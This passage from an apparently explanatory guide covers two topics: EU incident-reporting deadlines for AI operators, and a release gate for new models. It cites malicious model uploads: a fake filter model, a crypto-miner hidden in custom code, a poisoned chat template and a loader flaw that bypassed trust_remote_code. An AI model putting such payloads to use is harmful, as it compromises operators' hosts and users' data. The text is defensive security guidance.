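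According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, a customer complaint or a news report can start the manufacturer's reporting deadline, and the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The Commission wants "becoming aware" to mean much the same as under GDPR, where an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Strange output alone wouldn't normally meet that standard, but it does call for a prompt investigation, which an operator shouldn't postpone to delay the deadline.

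Operators should keep working to GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, although it may change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would extend it to 96 hours, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus* adds that controllers would have to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed on 3 November that no right or obligation had yet changed.

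The proposal would also simplify where to report. The Commission wanted a single EU entry point for several laws, while the Council prefers one in each country, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Until one of these exists, an operator may have to report the same incident to several authorities. Contracts with customers and insurers can set shorter deadlines, and operators outside the EU have their own national rules to check.

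### A gate for new models

A release gate is a set of checks that every new model, and every new version of an old one, has to pass before it serves users. Each check stops some failures and misses others:

| Check | What it would probably have stopped | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sources only | The fake Privacy Filter and `qwen2-tiny` | An attacker who controls an approved account |
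| Pinned revisions | A template that changes after approval, as Mir2k's did | Anything malicious in the approved revision |
| No custom model code by default | The `qwen2-tiny` miner | Poisoned templates, separate scripts and loader flaws |
| Restricted outbound traffic | The fake Llama model's upload of stolen data | Damage to local files and shared storage |
| Fixed-prompt test | Decoys without weights and most broken checkpoints | Working models with payloads, and rare faults |
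| Gradual rollout | Many faults too rare for the fixed prompts | A trigger that no early user happens to send |
| Rollback | Hours of bad output | Anything a payload has already done |

For approved sources, Cornelißen recommends following the link on the developer's official website, since anyone can put a famous model's name in a repository's title. For a version that someone else has quantised, the operator should check who made it, how long the account has been active and whether the publisher explains how they made the file. Download counts and likes are poor substitutes for these checks because they can be inflated, as they were for the fake Privacy Filter. After approval, the operator should record the revision and hashes and give every server the same files from an internal registry.

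Pinning a model's revision doesn't necessarily pin its custom code, because the configuration can refer to Python files in a different repository. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for pinning that code. It is simpler to have someone read the code, copy it into the internal registry, and allow custom code only for that model.

The rule against custom code also depends on an up-to-date loader. Transformers 5.5.0 and later include fixes for both flaws that let a configuration file bypass `trust_remote_code`, so the gate should require 5.5.0 or later, along with PyTorch 2.6 or later and its restricted reader.

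ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, by blocking the requests that write to a repository. Downloads and uploads go to the same website over an encrypted connection, so a filter has to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart. An internal registry avoids this problem. One machine with no valuable credentials downloads and checks the models, and the production servers have no route to the public internet. This wouldn't stop a payload from running, but it would cut off a miner or reverse shell that needs an outside server.

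The operator should run the fixed-prompt test on that separate machine, with the same serving software, chat template and settings as in production. The test can combine the cross-entropy check with a few dozen prompts with known answers, some requests for structured replies and a request that requires a tool call. The operator should save the results from a good version and compare the results from every later version with them. Updates to the serving engine need the same test, because a faulty kernel can ruin the output of a model whose files haven't changed.

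A gradual rollout then sends the new model a small share of real requests. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and the new model gets 1% of them. If 1% of healthy replies reach the length limit, about 10 of the day's 1,000 replies should reach it, give or take 3. A fault that turned another 1% of replies into random tokens would raise the count to about 20, which is enough to stop the rollout and investigate. If every reply were nonsense, about 42 users would receive one in the first hour, compared with more than 4,000 after a full release.

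The operator should start the rollout on a single machine, because a payload can run as soon as the model loads, no matter how few requests follow. In the `qwen2-tiny` campaign, nine machines began mining together, which can happen when an operator releases a model to many machines at once.

A rollback works only if the operator has kept the last good version of everything that affects the output: the weights, configuration, tokenizer, template, serving software and settings. Restoring only the weights won't help if the fault came from a new kernel. If foreign code could have run, the operator still has to isolate and rebuild the host before closing the incident, even if the rollback restores normal answers within minutes.
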